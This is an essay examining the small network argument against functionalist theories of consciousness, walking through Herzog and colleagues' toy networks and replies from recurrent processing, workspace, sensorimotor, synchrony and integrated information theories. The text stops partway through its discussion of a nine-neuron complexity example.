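# The small network argument against functionalist theories of consciousness

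## The theories the argument is aimed at

The small network argument is an objection to scientific theories that tie consciousness to a condition, usually some way of processing signals. The objection is that a network of a few neurons can often meet the condition, although hardly anyone would call such a network conscious. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) raised it against the leading models of the day in *Consciousness & the small network argument* and concluded that those models were incomplete.

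In this debate, "consciousness" means experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. Philosophers have long argued over whether any physical account could explain why people have experiences and cups, presumably, do not. Most of the theories at issue here set that problem aside and try to explain why a person consciously sees a thing at one moment and misses it at another, a narrower question that experiments can help answer.

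### Seeing and missing the same word

The usual tool for this is visual masking, in which an experimenter flashes a stimulus on a screen and follows it closely with a second pattern, the mask. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) found in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* that people fail to see the stimulus when the gap between it and the mask is shorter than about 50 milliseconds. At some intermediate gaps, people see the same stimulus on about half the trials.

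*Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* (Micher, Mazenko and Lamy, 2024) reports an experiment of this type with forty students. On a typical trial, a student saw a string of symbols, then an animal's name for 58 milliseconds, then another string of symbols. A second, easily readable animal name followed, and the student pressed a key to indicate whether that animal was larger or smaller than a shoebox. The student then rated how well they had seen the first name, from 0 (only the symbols) to 3 (a word they could name). Ratings varied even though the first name always appeared for the same length of time.

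Even when students rated the hidden word 0, they answered faster if it called for the same key as the visible word ("ant", then "fly") than if it called for a different key ("lion", then "fly"), though only in the faster half of their responses. On one trial in five, a row of Ws replaced the visible word, and the students had to sort the hidden word by size, guessing if necessary. They did better than chance even with words they had rated 0.

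Some researchers take a result like that to mean that people saw the word dimly and were too cautious to say so. Micher and colleagues reply, reasonably, that words students clearly saw affected slow responses as well as fast ones. If students had glimpsed some of the words they rated 0, those words should have affected slow responses too, and they didn't. So the brain can apparently read a word well enough to sort it by meaning while the person sees nothing, and a theory of consciousness has to explain what is different when the person does see it.

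Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, call an experiment with this structure a paradigm case. It has a conscious and an unconscious version, and a theory must account for the switch between them. In binocular rivalry, another paradigm case, a person shown a cat in one eye and a house in the other sees the cat for a few seconds, then the house, then the cat again. A network of six model neurons can account for the alternation, but Doerig and colleagues point out that this only makes it a model of rivalry. A theory of consciousness should identify what masking, rivalry and the other paradigm cases have in common. Ideally it should also cover the contrast between a person awake and the same person in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia.

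### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Theories answer these questions with conditions, and it matters whether a condition is necessary or sufficient. A bedside lamp gives no light unless its switch is on, so the switch being on is a necessary condition for the lamp to be lit. It isn't a sufficient condition, one that guarantees the result, because the lamp also needs a bulb and current. Switch, bulb and current together are sufficient for light in the room, but they aren't necessary, since a candle would also light it.

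A condition is necessary for consciousness if everything conscious meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is conscious. Doerig and colleagues want a theory to propose a mechanism that is both necessary and sufficient. The small network argument is about sufficiency, and Herzog and colleagues granted that many of the proposed features are necessary.

Suppose someone studies lamps only in a house where every lamp has current and a working bulb. Over thousands of trials, a lamp lights whenever its switch is on and goes dark whenever it is off. She could easily conclude that light requires only a closed switch, and nothing she saw in the house would show that she was wrong. She could find out by closing a switch screwed to a loose plank, with no current or bulb.

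Masking experiments compare trials on which participants see a stimulus with trials on which they don't. The participants are awake and conscious throughout, so anything else the brain contributes to consciousness is present on both kinds of trial, and the comparison can't isolate it. The experiments therefore give good evidence about which of a person's states are conscious, but much weaker evidence about which systems have conscious states at all. Comparing waking with anaesthesia bears somewhat more directly on the second question, because the whole person goes from conscious to unconscious, but both conditions still involve a human brain.

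Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, note that researchers calibrated their theories almost entirely on humans and other mammals, so it remains open which features of the human case are essential and which are incidental. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, think researchers should test theories on humans and leave out very different systems for now. It is also disputed whether the theorists meant their conditions to cover every system.

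### Functionalism and the charge of liberalism

Most of the proposed conditions for consciousness concern what a system does, and much of their appeal comes from functionalism, a position in the philosophy of mind. In functionalism, a mental state is defined by what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other mental states, not by what it is made of. Chandaria and colleagues compare the mind with a heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium.

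The main rival was the identity theory, on which each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism explains that this theory seems to imply that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our sensations, however similar its behaviour and inner organisation. Functionalists avoid that result. Many of them also identify the relevant roles with steps in a computation, a narrower position called computational functionalism.

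In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block argued that functionalists, in avoiding chauvinism, had made the opposite mistake, which he called liberalism. Chauvinism was his term for denying minds to things that have them, which functionalists had accused the identity theory of doing. Liberalism is granting minds to things that lack them.

Block illustrated functional definitions with a toy theory of pain. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes a person say "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. To turn this theory into a definition, one removes the mental words. Being in pain is then being in a state that skin damage causes and that causes both an "ouch" and a second state, which in turn wrinkles the brow. Block remarked that it would be easy to build a machine that satisfies this definition but feels no pain, using artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded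 "ouch" and two states related in the right way.

A functionalist will say that the toy theory is too crude, and that no such gadget would satisfy the definition a mature psychology would give. Block's best-known example therefore includes as much functional detail as the functionalist wants. In it, an artificial body is in radio contact with the population of China. Each of a billion people follows one simple rule, such as "if the posted state is G and input 17 comes on, send output 191 and change the posted state to M". Satellites display the current state to everyone. For an hour, the rules together reproduce the complete functional organisation of a human being. Block thought there was at least a strong initial doubt that there is anything it is like to be this system.

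He was wary of relying on that doubt, though, because a hunk of grey tissue intuitively seems no more likely to have feelings than a crowd of little men. Still, he argued, we know brains can have experiences because we have both, whereas we have no comparable evidence that the crowd can. Functionalists can insist that the crowd would feel whatever the simulated person feels, and Usher and colleagues report that the example has not persuaded most of them.

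I suspect the little pain machine is the more awkward of Block's two cases for scientific theories of consciousness. The other case imagines the population of China carrying out a complete functional description of a human being, which nobody has. The specifications that theorists have published are fairly short, much closer in size to the toy theory of pain.

### Five theories

Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version of it. In this theory, the mind contains many specialised processes, such as those for vision, hearing, memory and movement, which run side by side and unconsciously. They compete for entry to a shared workspace, and information is conscious when it wins and the workspace broadcasts it to all the other processes. In the neuronal version, information enters the workspace with a sudden burst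 of self-sustaining activity, called ignition. A masked word goes unseen because the mask keeps it out of the workspace. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, interpret Baars's theory to mean that information must be in the workspace to be conscious, but that this may not be sufficient, since a further "spotlight" selects what becomes conscious. Doerig and colleagues take broadcast to be sufficient.

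Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory explains consciousness without a workspace. When a word appears, signals first sweep forward from earlier to later stages of the visual system. Lamme holds that this sweep is unconscious, however much information the brain extracts during it. He holds that experience begins with recurrent processing, when later stages send signals back to earlier ones and this exchange binds features such as colour and shape into one percept. On this theory, the students in the masking experiment missed a word when the forward sweep occurred without the return signals.

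According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. David Rosenthal developed these theories in philosophy, and Hakwan Lau has brought them into neuroscience. A student's visual system may register "ant", but she sees the word consciously only if she also represents herself as seeing it. When the word is masked, she has such a representation about the mask but none about the word. Lau and Rosenthal link these representations to parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in monitoring one's own mental states. Authors disagree about how much a higher-order thought requires.

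In Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory, an experience is something a person does, and its quality lies in how sensation changes with movement. A sponge feels soft because it gives when pressed, and to feel the softness is to be ready to confirm this by pressing. Seeing differs from hearing because moving one's head or eyes changes the input in a different way. The theory applies less naturally to masking. Doerig and colleagues allow that a seen and an unseen word might involve different sensorimotor interactions, but they find the mechanism too vague to specify the difference.

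Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being a unified whole, and works back to what a physical system must be like to match them. According to the theory, consciousness is a system's irreducible cause-effect structure, which is the way its present state constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts would do separately. Phi measures how much of this structure is lost when one divides the system in the way that does the least damage. It is zero for a network whose signals only run forward and greater than zero for a network with loops. When several overlapping groups of neurons have phi above zero, only the one with the most is conscious, and a person sees a word if the word's representation is part of that group.

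Of the five, the global workspace and higher-order theories are plainly functionalist. According to each, performing a certain function is enough for consciousness, whatever performs it. Chandaria and colleagues also count the sensorimotor theory as functionalist, in a broad sense that treats the body's interactions with its surroundings as relevant functions.

Integrated information theory differs from most functionalist theories because it ties consciousness to the physical causation inside a system. Chandaria and colleagues describe a network of four on-off units with a phi of about 391, in the theory's own units, and a computer of 117 such units that reproduces the network's output exactly but has a phi below 6. On this theory, two systems that behave identically can therefore differ enormously in consciousness. The theory could still be called functionalist in a very wide sense, since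 any material with the same causal structure would have the same experience, but most functionalists don't hold that view.

Researchers disagree about whether recurrent processing theory is functionalist. Chandaria and colleagues class it as computational functionalism because they consider the feedback loops it requires for consciousness part of the computation's organisation. Doerig and colleagues group it with integrated information theory. They argue that for any network with loops, a network without loops can give the same outputs for the same inputs, so the loops affect how a system works but not what it does. Usher and colleagues think neither theory is easy to classify. The disagreement depends on how much of a system's internal wiring counts as part of "what a state does", and functionalists have never agreed on that.

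Block aimed his charge of liberalism at functionalists, so it applies to a theory only if that theory is functionalist. The small network argument applies to any theory that states a condition for consciousness that a handful of units could meet, whether that condition is a functional role or a loop between neurons.

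## The 2007 argument and its simplest networks

Herzog and colleagues made their case in a three-page article in the journal *Neural Networks*. Michael Herzog worked at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in a laboratory of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Wulfram Gerstner, also at EPFL, builds mathematical models of neurons, and Michael Esfeld is a philosopher at the University of Lausanne. Taylor, Freeman and Cleeremans (2007) introduced the special issue in which the article appeared. John Taylor, a mathematician at King's College London, was one of the modellers whom Herzog and colleagues criticised.

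Herzog and colleagues wrote in 2007 that less than twenty years earlier, most researchers had thought consciousness was beyond the reach of science. Since then, neuroscientists and modellers had proposed several brain processes to account for it. Herzog and colleagues admired this work but thought all the proposals had the same gap.

### The argument step by step

Applied to a single theory, their argument runs as follows.

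1. According to the theory, anything with a certain feature, F, is conscious.
2. A network of a few neurons has F.
3. That network is not conscious.
4. So F is not sufficient for consciousness, and the theory is incomplete.

F can be recurrent processing, synchronous firing or whatever else a theorist proposes. The argument is valid because F is sufficient for consciousness only if every system with F is conscious, so one unconscious system with F would show that F isn't sufficient. The small network serves as the counterexample, just as the switch on the loose plank does for the claim that a closed switch is sufficient for light.

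Anyone who wants to keep the theory unchanged therefore has to reject a premise. She can say that the theory was only ever about brains, deny that the little network has F, or accept that the network is conscious.

An unconscious network with F shows only that F isn't enough for consciousness. If F had nothing to do with consciousness, the theory would be wrong, not just incomplete. Herzog and colleagues say "incomplete" because they think most of the proposed features do matter. For example, consciousness of a stimulus seems to arise only several hundred milliseconds after the stimulus appears. A neuron's membrane holds a signal far more briefly, so the brain needs recurrent loops to keep the signal going. Herzog and colleagues call features like recurrence "trivially necessary" because much unconscious processing needs them too.

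Herzog and colleagues state the premise that the small network isn't conscious in two ways. When they introduce the argument, they write that the network "does not exhibit consciousness". In their summary, they describe it as a network to which "one would not like to assign consciousness". The second claim is weaker, because it only describes people's reluctance to call the network conscious. They offer no evidence that the networks lack experience, and it's hard to see what evidence they could have offered. They rely on readers to find it absurd that such small networks could be conscious.

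Herzog and colleagues hold that consciousness is accessible to natural science, and they don't intend their argument to show otherwise. They reject the conclusion of some philosophers, notably David Chalmers and Joseph Levine, that there is something about consciousness that physical science can't explain. They offer the small network argument as a benchmark for models of consciousness, the first of what they hope will be a set, and compare it with the shared data sets on which machine-learning researchers test their programs.

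Comparing the small network argument to a benchmark is a little generous. Researchers who run their programs on the same data set get scores they can compare. With the small network argument, a researcher looks for the smallest network that meets a theory's condition and then has to judge whether that network is conscious. Nobody can measure that, so two researchers can disagree about whether a theory has passed. Herzog and colleagues add that they don't see how any computational approach could pass at present without appealing to "unspecific or even mysterious forces". It is odd that they can't describe what would pass their own benchmark, though that may have been their reason for publishing it.

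### Two neurons in a loop

Their smallest network with a loop consists of two neurons that send signals to each other. When neuron A fires, it excites neuron B, which then excites A. How long this lasts depends on the strength of the connections. If each pass returns half the activity, a starting level of 100 falls to 50, then 25, and soon to almost nothing. If each pass returns all of it, the pair stays active until something interrupts it.

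The pair is a recurrent system, so if recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, these two neurons are conscious. Herzog and colleagues cite Victor Lamme for the view that recurrence is sufficient.

Lamme took recurrence to be sufficient for consciousness, or came very close. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), he treated its necessity as the easier question and called its sufficiency much more challenging, because two experiments seemed to count against it. In one, monkeys reported whether they could see a figure that differed from its background only in texture. When the experimenters added more trials without a figure, the monkeys grew cautious and failed to report some of the figures, but their visual cortex still showed the recurrent signals. In the other experiment, people watched a stream of letters for white vowels while squares occasionally appeared in the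 textured background. Afterwards half of them said they had seen no squares, yet recordings showed recurrent interactions between several of their visual areas.

Lamme argued that these results don't have to mean that recurrent processing can happen without experience. The monkeys may have seen the figures but set a high bar for reporting them, and the people may have seen the squares and forgotten them. He argued that behaviour can't show whether this happened, so neuroscientific evidence should also count. He suggested that researchers could even define consciousness as recurrent processing, much as biologists class dolphins as mammals despite their appearance.

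Other writers differ on how broad the claim is. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* takes the hypothesis to be that any system is conscious if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. *Open and closed loops* attributes to Lamme the narrower idea that recurrent processing within the visual cortex is sufficient for consciousness. The two-neuron network is a counterexample to the broad version but not to the narrow one.

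Even if Lamme meant the broad version, two bare units may not be doing what he called recurrent processing. He describes an exchange of information between higher and lower visual areas, and also within areas, through feedback and sideways connections. This exchange binds the features of a scene together. When two neurons merely excite each other, neither is a higher stage than the other. That alone may not disqualify them, since Lamme allows sideways connections. The more serious difficulty is that neither neuron represents anything, so they have no features of a scene to bind.

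*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), a joint article by proponents of five theories, supports this reading. Lamme is a co-author, and the proponents filled in a table of their own theories' commitments. In the row for recurrent processing theory, the computational feature is perceptual organisation through interactions between "units representing individual features". According to the same row, recurrent processing is sufficient for experience with or without attention or report, and animals as distant from us as insects might share the basic mechanism.

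Two neurons in a dish don't fit that description, but a slightly larger network does. If neuron A is connected to a sensor for red light and neuron B to a detector for round shapes, and A and B remain linked, a red, round object makes both fire. Each strengthens the other's response, so they respond more to the two features together than to either alone. This is a very primitive form of grouping, and the network has four parts, or a few more if the shape detector needs several units. The objection is right about the example Herzog and colleagues chose, but it does little to help the theory.

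Some of Lamme's own reasoning makes it harder for him to insist on a larger network. He doubted that the frontal and parietal areas could make processing conscious, because neurons fire in the same way at the back of the brain as at the front. He also pointed out that recurrent processing makes the sending and receiving neurons active at the same time, which is the condition under which the connections between them change. Recurrent processing therefore lets the brain learn, while a purely forward sweep leaves no lasting trace. But two neurons that excite each other can be active at the same time just as neurons in a large network can. Lamme does write in one place of recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength", but he gives no figure.

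Lamme later looked for a minimum, and proposed in *Is it all about distance, or time?* that conscious representations depend on recurrent processing that extends over space and time. A neuron in the visual cortex can't respond differently to figure and background until information has travelled about 20 millimetres. In one study, signs of shared information between points 10 centimetres or more apart distinguished minimally conscious patients from those in a vegetative state. Lamme left open how far the processing has to extend.

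It would be strange for consciousness to depend on distance, and a distance requirement wouldn't exclude small networks anyway, because two neurons could be given longer fibres. The number of processing steps, which he also mentions, looks more promising, but a ring of twenty neurons already takes a signal through twenty steps before it returns. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), he acknowledges that many theories seem to imply that all beings, or even lifeless objects, are conscious, and he asks whether the theories need "missing ingredients" that would set a lower limit.

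A theorist can also keep loops central to the account without claiming that any loop is enough for consciousness. *Open and closed loops* treats consciousness as closed-loop processing but doesn't consider every form of that processing essential. Its authors' own computer model of attention depends heavily on signals returning to earlier stages, and they say that it doesn't explain consciousness. A theorist in their position can agree with Herzog and colleagues about the two neurons and still look for the right kind of loop.

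### Seven neurons that settle on a winner

The next network, called winner-take-all, comes from models in which brain cells compete. Its units suppress one another until only the one with the strongest input remains active. Stephen Grossberg proposed that conscious states are resonant states, in which the winner and the neurons that feed it keep each other active for a few hundred milliseconds. Taylor similarly proposed that the winner stays active for about as long as working memory lasts. Working memory is the short-term store that holds a phone number while one dials it.

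Herzog and colleagues say that three competing neurons and three input neurons are enough, with every competitor connected to every input. They allow for a seventh neuron to control vigilance, Grossberg's term for how closely an input must match a stored pattern.

The input neurons might respond to red, round and striped things. Each of three competing neurons then has strong connections to two of these inputs: red and round for a tomato, round and striped for a beach ball, and red and striped for a barber's pole. When a tomato appears, the tomato neuron gets two strong signals and the other two get one each. The tomato neuron suppresses the others and sends signals back to the red and round neurons, which fire harder and excite it further. The network has then settled into a resonant state, and it learns as the connections that took part grow stronger.

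If a red beach ball with stripes appears, all three input neurons fire, but whichever competitor wins, its pattern covers only two of the three features. When the vigilance neuron's setting is low, this partial match is enough for the network to settle. When the setting is high, the vigilance neuron switches off the winner so that another competitor can become active.

This seven-neuron network plainly meets the condition it is supposed to meet. Lamme described recurrent processing in the brain's visual system, so one can argue about whether two abstract units do the same thing. Grossberg and Taylor described networks, and a network with fewer units is still a network of that kind. The seven neurons resonate, hold a winner and learn in the sense the models define. They are also considerably more capable than the looped pair, since they can recognise three patterns and reject a poor match.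 Perhaps that makes some people a little less sure that the network is not conscious, but Herzog and colleagues clearly expect most readers to have the same intuition about both networks.

It's less clear that either modeller made the claim the network refutes. Grossberg had said that he was not yet asserting that every resonant state is conscious. Taylor (1999), in *The slippery slopes of connectionist consciousness*, argued that the idea that consciousness arises from stable recurrent activity needed "considerable modification". He based this on what scientists knew about the brain's networks, not on small networks.

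Taylor responded in the same special issue. A blog post, *The Small Network Argument* (2009), quotes his commentary, in which he called the criterion interesting and its result "disturbing" because many neural models failed it. In his version, a model of consciousness is suspect if it works with only about 10 to 100 neurons. His size requirement was stricter than that of Herzog and colleagues, since a model that needed fifty neurons would still be suspect. But his verdict was milder, since a suspect model may still turn out to be right, whereas a model that implies an unconscious network is conscious is false.

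### Three neurons in step

Andreas Engel, Wolf Singer, Rodolfo Llinás and others linked consciousness to neurons that fire in rhythm or in synchrony. The idea is attractive partly because synchrony could let the brain group the features of an object. Different neurons respond to an apple's colour and its shape. If those neurons fire in step while the ones responding to the table fire at other moments, the timing marks the colour and shape as belonging together.

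The corresponding small network has three neurons, all linked to one another and firing in synchrony. Herzog and colleagues conclude that if synchrony is the main characteristic of consciousness, these three neurons are conscious. Rhythmic firing alone requires only one neuron. In a footnote, they mention a three-equation model of a single neuron that can oscillate by itself.

The small network is hardly needed to challenge the view that synchrony is sufficient for consciousness, because generalised epileptic seizures are a much larger counterexample that doesn't depend on intuitions about tiny systems. During these seizures, neurons across the brain fire intensely and in close synchrony, and the person loses consciousness. Mudrik and colleagues list this among the facts that integrated information theory is meant to explain. Defending the view would require saying that people are conscious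 during these seizures, which conflicts with the evidence doctors use every day.

A defender of synchrony can reply that the synchrony has to be selective, with some neurons firing in step while others do not. In a seizure nearly all neurons fire together, so their timing doesn't distinguish one group from another, and the same is true of the three neurons. But selective synchrony needs only two groups, one for the apple and one for the table, and each can consist of two neurons. So a network of four neurons can satisfy the revised theory, even though the theory gives the right result for seizures.

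Here the small network argument goes beyond ordinary counterexamples. A theorist can often adjust the condition to fit a medical case, because the case shows what was wrong with the old version. The four neurons meet the new condition as written, which shows that it is still too easy to meet but not how to adjust it.

### A thermostat

The sensorimotor theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë ties experience to the way sensations change with movement, so Herzog and colleagues look for the simplest thing that both senses and acts. They choose a thermostat and describe it as two neurons. A sensory neuron responds to temperature and signals an output neuron, which switches a heater on and off.

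They call the thermostat a control loop, but the two neurons alone don't form a loop. The signal runs one way, from sensor to switch, and the loop closes only because the heater warms the air and the air warms the sensor. If someone moved the sensor into the garden and left the heater indoors, the two neurons would work exactly as before, but there would be no loop. So the thermostat meets the condition only together with its heater and its room. This is hardly a problem for the sensorimotor theory, which is based on interaction with the surroundings, but it means that "two neurons" undercounts the parts.

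The thermostat doesn't count against every theory on the list. In recurrent processing theory it is unconscious, because its two neurons have no loop between them. In the sensorimotor theory, the two looped neurons have no experience, because they don't act on anything. The seven neurons send signals back to their inputs and the three synchronous neurons are linked to one another, so both networks also count against the claim that any recurrence is sufficient for consciousness.

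A better reply for O'Regan and Noë is that sensing and acting aren't enough, because their theory also requires a perceiver to have mastered the link between the two. She must know in practice how her sensations will change if she moves. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* separates "sensory-motor loops" from "knowledge of sensory-motor loops" in its table of approaches to consciousness in robots. The thermostat has a loop but, it seems, no knowledge of it. Suppose an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring alone. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, which makes the room colder, so the cooler stays on. Nothing in the device registers that its action now has the opposite effect. A driver whose steering wheel began to work in reverse would notice within seconds.

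I think this reply succeeds against the thermostat, but I'm less sure that it succeeds against slightly more complex devices. One could add a unit that stores the temperature when the switch closes, a second that compares it with the temperature ten minutes later, and a third that reverses the switch's rule if the temperature changed the wrong way. This device would cope with the electrician. With about five units, it tracks how its sensations depend on its actions and adjusts what it does. Defenders of the theory could say that mastery involves far more than this, and it may well, but they would have to say what. O'Regan and Noë did ask for more, since they held that consciousness also requires attention and planning.

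Requiring all four features together wouldn't help much. The seven-neuron network already has loops and a competition. Its input neurons could take signals from temperature sensors, the winner of the competition could control a heater, and its neurons could fire in selective synchrony. The result would have perhaps a dozen parts, and few people would think it any more likely to experience warmth.

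### Synapses, living tissue and higher-order thoughts

Near the end of the article, Herzog and colleagues say that similar considerations hold for theories they haven't discussed. They name Hans Flohr's theory, which links consciousness to a type of connection between neurons called the NMDA synapse; John Searle's, which links it to biological tissue; and the higher-order theories of David Rosenthal and Edmund Rolls. They make this claim in one sentence and build no networks to support it.

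If the condition is having NMDA synapses, two living neurons joined by one would meet it. These synapses pass their full signal only when the receiving neuron is already active, which makes them useful for learning, and Lamme thought they might help explain why recurrent processing matters. Unlike the earlier examples, the two neurons couldn't be abstract units in a computer, because the condition requires a particular molecule.

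Searle's case is different because it depends on how we read his claim. If he required only living tissue, a single skin cell would meet the condition and no network would be necessary. But Searle didn't think that any tissue would do. He thought that brains produce consciousness through biological powers that a computer simulation of a brain would lack. He didn't know which powers those are, so nobody can build a small sample of tissue that has them and nothing else. Herzog and colleagues could fairly complain that this leaves the theory vague and unfinished, but the small network argument works only against a condition definite enough for someone to meet.

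Higher-order theories are somewhere in between. Suppose one unit responds to light and a second responds to the first. The second unit could count as representing that the first is active, or as a slightly delayed light detector, and the wiring alone doesn't settle which. Mudrik and colleagues report that some recent versions require only a "lean" higher-order state that tracks how reliable a perception is. Three units could do something like that if two were light sensors and the third fired only when they agreed. Other versions require the higher-order state to represent the full content of the perception. Proponents list, as one challenge for their theories, explaining in neural or computational terms what distinguishes a higher-order representation from a first-order one. Until they do, neither critics nor defenders can show whether the three units have a higher-order state.

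## Adding attention, cognition, size or complexity

A theorist who agrees that two looped neurons aren't conscious will probably say that they lack something, and can keep the loop as one of several requirements for consciousness. Herzog and colleagues expected this reply and noted that modellers often add such requirements without spelling them out. They considered four additions: attention, cognition, the number of neurons and the complexity of the network.

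To refute a repaired theory, a critic needs an unconscious system that has both the original feature and the added one. The system doesn't have to be small. Herzog and colleagues' examples include two that aren't, a calculator and an enormous chain of neurons.

### Attention

O'Regan and Noë had already added attention and planning to their sensorimotor theory. Much driving is automatic, and on their account a driver consciously perceives a road sign only when she attends to it to plan her route. A thermostat doesn't attend to anything, so it would have no experience.

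Herzog and colleagues answer that a small network can have attention too. It needs one extra input from a second group of neurons, which may contain very few cells. In the seven-neuron network, a red, round and striped ball sends equally strong signals to the tomato, beach-ball and barber's-pole neurons. If an eighth neuron slightly excites the beach-ball neuron, the beach-ball neuron wins the competition. The extra input acts as the goal of finding beach balls. Neuroscientists often use the word "attention" in this sense, for a goal that biases a competition between stimuli.

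Taylor's (2007) CODAM model has a richer notion of attention. The model, whose name stands for "corollary discharge of attention movement", borrows from control engineering. One module holds the goal, and a controller sends the signal that moves attention towards it. A copy of that signal goes to a monitor, which uses it to help bring the target into working memory. The monitor also checks the copy against the goal and sends the controller a correction. Taylor thought the copy of the signal was the crucial component for consciousness.

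One extra input doesn't provide attention as control, but Taylor's model of it has only six modules, and he described the signals between them without specifying individual neurons. Someone could build each module from two or three units and still follow his description, so the whole model would have fewer than twenty units. It could attend to only a couple of things, but it would have a goal, a controller, a copy of the controller's signal and a monitor. So the small network argument seems to apply to attention as control as well as attention as bias. Taylor wrote only that research on attention might uncover what is "necessary, if not sufficient", for consciousness.

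Michael Graziano's attention schema theory is more demanding, because it requires the brain to represent what attention is as well as where it is directed. Doerig and colleagues think this plausibly requires more than a tiny network. They add that if modelling attention only means keeping a map of where processing is enhanced, the small network argument may still apply.

### Cognition

A functionalist might add thinking as a requirement for consciousness. Herzog and colleagues reply that a basic calculator beats most people at finding the square root of 2, presumably without being conscious. The program needs only a few lines. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replaces the guess with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. After four steps, the guess is correct to eleven decimal places.

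A calculator has thousands of transistors, so it's not a small network in the way the two neurons are. It does have the recurrence that Lamme's theory requires, at least in the broad version, because circuits commonly store a bit using two gates that each feed their output into the other. If arithmetic counts as cognition, the calculator has both recurrence and cognition.

But few theorists who say consciousness requires cognition have arithmetic in mind. A person working out a square root knows why she needs it, would notice an implausible answer, and can stop to do something else, whereas the calculator can only do arithmetic. The objection is fair, but theorists must then say which abilities matter, and many of the obvious candidates also operate on things people don't consciously see. The students in the masking experiment sorted animals by size when they had consciously seen only symbols.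 Doerig and colleagues cite a study in which expert chess players analysed positions unconsciously, and Herzog and colleagues cite one in which a masked signal to stop led people to hold back a response.

These experiments are better evidence than the calculator because they don't depend on anyone's intuition about machines. But the people in them were conscious of other things, so the experiments can't show whether a system could have all of these abilities and no experience at all.

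### The number of neurons

The easiest addition to a functionalist theory is a size requirement. According to *The function(s) of consciousness*, researchers widely accept that consciousness is "big", meaning that it depends on large-scale, interconnected cortical networks.

Herzog and colleagues imagine a row of neurons, each connected only to its left and right neighbours. They see no obvious reason why a row of ten billion should be better at producing consciousness than a row of three. Since neighbours are connected in both directions, the long row has billions of loops, so it is recurrent as well as large.

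This is too quick. Three on-off neurons with no outside input have only eight possible joint states, so they must start repeating within eight steps. But mathematicians have shown that a long enough row of simple units, each responding only to itself and its two neighbours, can carry out any computation if the units follow the right rule. Functionalists have good reason to care about this difference, because their theories are about what a system does. The example does show that length isn't enough, because ten billion neurons following a duller rule would do nothing interesting.

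In his commentary, Taylor called models suspect if a hundred or so neurons were enough to make them work. According to Doerig and colleagues, he also claimed there that full consciousness occurs only in networks with many neurons. They answer that millions of neurons all doing the same thing behave like a single neuron, so size alone can't be sufficient. Generalised seizures come close to being a real example of such uniform activity.

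The cerebellum is another counterexample to the idea that a network with enough neurons is conscious, and unlike an endless row of cells, it is a real one. Tononi (2005), in *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain*, points out that the cerebellum has even more neurons than the cerebral cortex yet doesn't contribute to consciousness.

None of this refutes Taylor if he meant that a network needs something else as well as many neurons to be conscious. His criterion for a suspect model is also more interesting than a count of neurons, because it concerns how many neurons a mechanism needs to work. If a mechanism couldn't run on a hundred neurons, a larger network would be necessary for it to work at all.

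### Nine neurons with a rich repertoire

The cerebellum and the cortex differ in how their neurons interact, which suggests that complexity is what matters. Herzog and colleagues agree that complexity is of primary importance, since networks with the same number of neurons can behave trivially or in complicated ways depending on how they are connected. They chose to test the best-developed proposal, which Tononi and Edelman made in *Consciousness and complexity* (1998).

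*On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* summarises the hypothesis that a group of neurons contributes directly to conscious experience only if it belongs to a functional cluster, a set of neurons that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. The cluster must also become highly integrated within hundreds of milliseconds and be highly differentiated, meaning that its activity at any moment is one of a very large number of possible patterns.

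Information theory makes these ideas measurable. The entropy of a unit, H, is the number of bits needed on average to specify its state. A neuron that is equally likely to be in any of 2^p states has an entropy of p bits. Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues (1998), in *Functional Clustering*, built three quantities from this:

- Integration is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole: I(X) = H(x₁) + … + H(xₙ) − H(X). It is zero if the units are independent.
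- Mutual information is what two groups share: MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A and B together).
- The functional cluster index is the integration inside a group divided by the mutual information between the group and everything else.

Neural complexity also uses mutual information. To calculate it, one works out the mutual information between each unit and the rest of the system and averages the results, does the same for groups of two, three and so on, up to half the system, and then adds the averages. According to *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates*, the total should be highest when the units are partly in step and partly independent, and lowest when they are completely ordered or disordered.

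Herzog and colleagues build their network from nine neurons in three clusters of three, with weak connections between the clusters. Each neuron's state has p bits. The three neurons in a cluster settle on each bit in turn by majority vote, taking 100 milliseconds for the first bit, 50 for the second and 200/2^k for bit k. If they start at 100, 110 and 011, the majorities are 1, 1 and 0, so all three neurons hold 110 after 175 milliseconds. The votes take less than 200 milliseconds in total, however large p is.

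If the starting states are random and a cluster has reached full agreement, each neuron has an entropy of p bits. The whole cluster also has an entropy of p bits, because knowing one neuron's state gives the other two. Integration is therefore 3p − p = 2p bits. For three units, neural complexity covers only groups of one, and each neuron shares p bits with the other two, so complexity is p bits. At p = 10, integration is 20 bits and complexity is 10. If the cluster shares a tenth of a bit with the other six neurons, its cluster index is 20 divided by 0.1, or 200, and weaker connections to those neurons raise the index further.

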